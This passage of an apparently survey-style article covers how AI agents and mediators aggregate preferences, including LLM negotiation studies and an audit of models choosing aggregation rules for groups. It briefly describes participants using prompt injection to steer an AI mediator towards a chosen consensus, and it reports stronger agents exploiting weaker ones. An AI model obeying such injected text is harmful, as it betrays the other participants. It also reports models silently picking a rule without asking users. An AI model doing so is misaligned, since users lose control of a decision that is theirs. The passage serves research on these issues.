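If the benchmark is fixed, the sizes of the values matter. The first agent contributes 0.25 × 6, or 1.5, in favour of X, while the others contribute 0.75 × 1, or 0.75, in favour of Y. If the benchmark is an average of the agents' own answers, only the probability of winning a comparison matters, which can't exceed 100%. The first agent prefers X almost always, nearly 50 percentage points above a coin toss, so it contributes 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13, in favour of X. The others prefer Y 73% of the time, 23 points above a coin toss, so they contribute 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17, in favour of Y.

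This is the familiar conflict between maximising total utility and following the majority, but here a technical setting settles it. An engineer might choose that setting to make training more stable, without realising that it also determines whether strong preferences count for more.

An agent's position in the network matters too. When agents share a reference, an agent with faulty or manipulated preferences shifts the outcome in proportion to its influence, so one well-placed agent can decide the result for a very large group. If the first agent in the example stops updating while the other two keep observing it, those two end up giving answer X 71% of the time, although both prefer Y. A mediator who limited the number of copies of each model could therefore still miss the most influential agent. Vojnović's results are mainly mathematical, but in a small experiment, three language models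 that shared a reference and had a fixed benchmark reached the answer the theory predicts.

### Should agents negotiate or just respond?

Language models can also bargain with one another in ordinary language. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiations with over 30 models and up to ten agents at a time. The agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable agents increased the total gains from agreement, but they also took more from weaker agents. Differences in ability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Giving models more computation to think during the negotiation didn't reliably improve their results.

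A mediator that accepts only limited responses gives strong agents fewer ways to use their ability. An agent that can only name a number can't wear the others down or make a misleading argument. Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, list further problems with open discussion among language models, including that agents who speak first or are more articulate can have undue influence. In their proposal for recommendation systems, each stakeholder, such as tourists, hotels or local residents, has an agent that submits a ranked list, and a voting rule combines the lists.

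Participants can also use free text to attack an AI mediator directly. Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, in which a participant writes a statement to steer the mediating model towards a particular consensus. Participants cannot submit such text to a mediator that accepts only a number or a choice between two options.

Limited responses don't remove every advantage, because a stronger agent may be better at working out a profitable lie wherever the procedure isn't strategyproof.

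Keeping agents quiet also has a drawback. Negotiators can discover new options and explain why something matters to them, but a mediator that asks only about its own proposals may miss those options and reasons. Forster and colleagues cite an experiment by Uchoa and co-authors that compared a language model acting as mediator with a formal aggregation rule. The mediator could favour marginalised groups, while the rule tended to maximise overall utility. The experiment tested only one rule, and other rules can give very different results.

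*Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise between the two approaches for managers of airspace sectors who have to agree on how to reroute flights. The managers keep their costs private and take turns announcing which option is currently most profitable for them. Each announcement changes the token payments attached to that option. They continue until everyone picks the same option or is almost indifferent. If a manager doesn't have enough tokens for the deal, a central authority starts another round with proposed options that give more weight to that manager's costs.

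Im and colleagues prove that this process ends after a finite number of rounds. The authority can trade speed for efficiency by adjusting a setting similar to a tax. However, each manager's choices are public, so the process reveals more than the total of those choices.

None of these studies compares open negotiation with a series of limited responses. Zhang and colleagues tested language models in open negotiation, while the agents in Im and colleagues' framework choose by a profit formula. Uchoa and co-authors come closer, but they compared two ways of combining opinions. To find out how much limited responses protect weaker agents, researchers would need to run the same language models, with the same preferences, under both arrangements.

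### Who chooses the rule?

People increasingly ask language models to make recommendations for groups, which makes the model the mediator. Suppose two people rate five options from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who asks | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest sum, but option D is best for the less satisfied participant. The ratings don't determine whether the sum or that participant's satisfaction matters more, so anyone who recommends one option has also chosen a way of combining the ratings.

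This example comes from *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026), an audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Du gave each model 1,200 cases in which the two rules pick different options. Half the cases used random ratings, and half used real ratings from pairs of people who had rated the same five films.

When the request didn't mention how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases without first asking which rule to use. When the user reserved that decision, the models almost never recommended one option. They explained which option each rule would favour and asked the user to choose. They still recommended an option in 83% to 100% of cases when it was both people's favourite, so the reservation didn't simply make them unhelpful.

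When the user told the models to choose a reasonable method themselves, they always recommended an option but often disagreed on which one. The table shows how often each model picked the option with the highest sum.

| | Random ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 81% | 86% |

In nearly all other cases, they picked the option whose lower rating was highest. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which one to use, so the differences didn't come from arithmetic mistakes.

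The models' choices were also unstable. Repeating the same request changed the recommended option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Presenting the options as restaurants or trips changed it in 14% to 24% of cases. A group that lets a model choose the rule could therefore get a different decision by asking again.

Specifying the rule in advance avoids this instability, but the group still has to agree on the rule. In the example, the person who asks rates option C at 1 and option D at 4, so they have good reason to request the rule that favours the less satisfied person. The other person, who rates these options at 9 and 4, has good reason to prefer the sum. In Du's experiment, one user's instruction sets the rule for both users.
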